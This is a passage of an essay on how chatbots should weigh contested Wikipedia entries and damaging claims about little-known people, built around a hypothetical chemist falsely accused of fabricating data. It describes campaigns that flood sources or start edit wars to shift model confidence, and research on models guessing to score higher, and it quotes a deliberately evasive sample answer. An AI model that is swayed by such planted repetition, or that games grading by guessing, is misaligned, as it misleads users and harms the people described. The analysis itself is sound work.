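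Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained a model to name the document it had learned a fact from. If that worked on a full training set, a chatbot with search turned off could report that its only basis for the accusation was a 2023 copy of Varrold's entry. But their study also used synthetic documents, and far fewer documents than a commercial model trains on.

Labels could also backfire if the model learned to treat all contested text as unreliable, because the most heavily disputed entries often have the most carefully checked footnotes. A good label would describe the particular sentence and the result of checking it.

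### How far to rely on Wikipedia

Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, argues in a July 2026 article among Techdirt's *Wikipedia stories* that its rules mostly work, because disputes lead editors to look for more and better sources, which makes the entry stronger. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism drew a similar lesson from its investigation of paid editing. Johnson and colleagues cite research that found bias on US political topics steadily decreased over English Wikipedia's first ten years.

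Gustafson concedes, however, that "second-tier" entries don't consistently get enough attention. Gustafson's recent repairs include entries on Balkan politicians, wealthy businessmen outside the United States and people accused of sexual harassment. Models are likely to depend heavily on Wikipedia for information about people like these, so the argument from the rules is weakest for the entries where Wikipedia's accuracy matters most to a model's answers.

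Critics such as Dershowitz and Rindsberg want readers to be warier of politically sensitive entries, and want technology companies to be more open about who writes them. A chatbot could disclose this by mentioning that one account wrote 68 percent of the text it is quoting. But discounting every entry on a contested subject would penalize well-watched entries on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and not Varrold's, since hardly anyone has argued over hers.

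A third option is to use Wikipedia only to find the underlying sources. Wikipedia has a similar rule for its editors, who can't cite one entry as a source for another. Checking the sources would catch the false sentence about Varrold, but editors also choose the footnotes. If a campaign has deleted a critical report along with the sentence it supported, a chatbot that follows the remaining footnotes will miss both. To find them, it would have to look through older versions of the entry or search independently. Many sources are also behind paywalls or exist only on paper.

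The best policy probably depends more on the claim than on the person. A chatbot can take Varrold's field or birthplace from the entry, since few people would bother to falsify them and a mistake would do little damage. For an accusation, a disputed label or a suspiciously flattering sentence, it should open the sources. An entry may contain only a few of these, so the work is manageable.

### Disputes started on purpose

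Any rule that discounts disputed claims gives campaigners a reason to start disputes. A governor convicted of fraud could pay someone to keep deleting the conviction from his entry until chatbots described it as contested.

A model should give a contested entry less weight but still give full weight to the evidence behind it. Suppose the claim that the governor was convicted starts with a 1 percent chance of being true, and a published court judgment is 5,000 times as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. The judgment alone would raise the probability to 98.1 percent, and an entry that tripled the odds would raise it to 99.3 percent. A manufactured dispute that made the entry worthless as evidence would therefore help the governor by about one percentage point.

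An edit war should therefore prompt a chatbot to check the claim, and the result should determine how confident it is. It should give little weight to the number of people objecting, since one person can run 26 accounts, and look instead at whether any of them has produced a source that contradicts the claim.

This doesn't protect every true fact. If the only evidence of a local official's misconduct is in a newspaper that never went online, a chatbot can't read that evidence, and a campaign might make the fact look doubtful. The chatbot can only name the newspaper and admit that it couldn't check the story. Campaigners could also try to get the newspaper's rating lowered. A chatbot that reads the story instead of relying on the rating is harder to influence this way.

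### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence favors one of them. For example, "Some say Varrold fabricated data, while others deny it" gives an accusation copied from one entry the same weight as the result of an inquiry.

Johnson and colleagues point out that presenting a fact as an opinion violates Wikipedia's neutrality policy, just as presenting an opinion as a fact does, so neutrality does not mean adopting a "middle ground". Their example of a fact presented as an opinion is a sentence saying that scientists "believe" the Earth is round.

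Whether a model should attribute a claim depends on what people disagree about. An inquiry's published result settles whether it found that Varrold fabricated data. Whether a politician is "authoritarian" depends partly on how one defines the word, so a model should name who uses the label and what conduct they point to, however many sources agree. Many disputes involve both facts and definitions. The entry "Gaza genocide" involves factual questions about conduct and intent as well as a legal characterization, and a model can state well-documented facts plainly while attributing the characterization.

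Recent events are the hardest to weigh, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because sources disagree and nobody has had time to sort them out. A dated statement such as "As of March 2023, the university had not published a result" is more useful than "the matter is controversial", and the reader learns from it what to look for next.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true 80 percent of the time. Researchers often measure the mismatch as

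calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where they have sorted N answers into groups by confidence and nᵦ is the number in each group.

A low average calibration error can hide poor calibration on questions about little-known people. Suppose a model answers 900 questions about famous people with 95 percent confidence and gets 95 percent right. It also answers 100 questions about people like Varrold with 90 percent confidence and gets half of them right. The model's overall calibration error is only 0.04, but its confidence on the second group is 40 points too high.

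Research on whether older models' confidence matched their accuracy gave mixed results, and current models may do better. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that large models' probabilities matched their accuracy well on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a close match after pretraining and a worse one after further training. When Miao Xiong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence that year, the figures mostly fell between 80 and 100 percent and were usually too high. But Katherine Tian and colleagues found that chatbots' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their underlying probabilities.

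Models may guess instead of admitting uncertainty partly because of how developers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above t. If t is 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points.

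Better grading wouldn't fully protect a model from a campaign. Calibration tests use questions with known answers, and a model can learn from them how often text like its training data is right. A campaign makes one claim unusually common, which raises the model's confidence in the claim without making it more likely to be true. The reworded reports in Metales and colleagues' experiment had the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Auditors could test for this effect by measuring calibration separately on claims that spread from a single source.

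### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules say

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells models to describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, and says that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is itself an agenda. It also requires models to be forthright about how confident they are.

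Two of the rules apply to the accusation against Varrold. Withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as a lie by omission, so a model that mentions the inquiry must also give its result. The factual parts of an answer also shouldn't change with the wording of the question, so someone who asks why Varrold fabricated data should get the same facts as someone who asks whether she did. OpenAI updated the spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

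Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence, even where that conflicts with official bodies, so Claude should not treat the university's notice as beyond question. It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It also counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception if they create a false impression. "A newspaper reported that Varrold fabricated data" would be accurate but would still break this rule.

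Neither company's general principles specify how much weight a model should give a contested encyclopedia entry. Anthropic says it might give Claude more specific guidance on how to weigh search results. Its constitution uses an encyclopedia as an example of a source people can reasonably trust without checking, provided they have good reason to expect it to be accurate.

Several of OpenAI's examples about real people concern contact details. A model may list real estate agents' business contacts but not employees' home addresses. That is sensible, but an accusation can do more harm than an address and may be false. The constitution lists defamation and privacy among the subjects that need particular delicacy, which leaves much to the model's judgment.

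Published rules are also only goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec a formal framework for model behavior, and OpenAI does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, scored 94 percent on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2025), but that is little evidence that a chatbot gets a chemist's biography right.

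### Damaging claims about little-known people

The right level of confidence for stating a claim depends on the cost of being wrong. If F is the harm from stating a false claim and W is the harm from withholding a true one, a model should state the claim as fact only when its probability is above

F / (F + W)

The threshold is 50 percent if falsely accusing someone of fabricating data is as bad as failing to mention a true accusation, and 95 percent if it is 19 times as bad. Four independent reports against Varrold would barely reach 95 percent, and four copies of one entry would fall far short.

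There is a good case for a higher threshold when the person is little known. Plenty of coverage will contradict a false claim about a president, but Varrold's prospective employer may read only a chatbot's answer about her. The constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Applied here, the exercise shows that a false accusation made in one conversation could also reach everyone else who looks her up.

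However, demanding strong evidence can protect people who have done wrong. Victims of harassment often have no court judgment to point to, and a small-town official may have only one reporter covering them. Institutions also clear people they should have disciplined. So a model shouldn't require a conviction or an official finding. Documents, or two independently researched reports, could be enough. The threshold should also be lower for conduct in a public job, because withholding a true claim about an official does more harm to the public than withholding one about a private person.

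A model can sometimes mention an accusation that it shouldn't state as fact. If someone asks about the accusation directly, and a reporter investigated it, the model can name the reporter's outlet, describe the evidence and include the accused person's reply. It shouldn't volunteer a weak accusation in answer to a general question about the person, because attribution doesn't undo the damage. A newspaper that copied its claim from Wikipedia isn't worth citing except to explain how the error spread.

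The same reasoning applies to praise. Falsely saying that a surgeon has a qualification could hurt patients more than most insults would hurt the surgeon. So the standard should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, and damaging claims about private people are the most common case where that harm is large.

### Three answers about Varrold

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Ines Varrold fabricated data. The chatbot has retrieved her entry, the page history, the four reports from 2023 and the university's notice.

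An overconfident answer:

> Yes. In 2022 an inquiry found that Varrold had fabricated data, as several news outlets have reported.

An evasive answer:

> Some sources have raised allegations about Varrold's research data, while others dispute them. You may want to consult several sources.

A well-judged answer:

> I found no good evidence that she did. Her university opened an inquiry into one of her papers in 2022, and its published result cleared her. Four news reports from early 2023 say the inquiry found fabrication, but none cites the university's result. They appear to repeat a false sentence that was in her Wikipedia entry at the time. I've seen the university's notice but not the data, so I can't rule out a problem the inquiry missed.

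In the overconfident answer, the model counts copies as confirmation and ignores the most direct source. Adding "reportedly" would barely improve the answer, since readers would still think several newsrooms had looked into the matter.

The evasive answer contains no clearly false statement, but it would probably leave an employer more suspicious of Varrold. It mentions a dispute but not who is on each side or what evidence they have. Its advice to consult several sources is bad here, because a reader who followed it would find four reports that agree with one another and are wrong.

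The well-judged answer starts with the conclusion and then gives the evidence. It mentions the false reports because the user may come across them, and it uses "appear to repeat" because matching text and dates suggest copying without proving it. It makes its uncertainty clear by specifying what the chatbot checked and what it couldn't. A figure such as "98.5 percent certain" would add nothing, because the probabilities behind it would be guesses.

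With search turned off, the same chatbot should say less. If it only associates Varrold's name with an inquiry, it could say that it has no reliable information about any finding against her and suggest checking with her university. If the user had only asked who Varrold is, a good answer could describe her work in chemistry and leave out the inquiry, which concerned one paper and cleared her.
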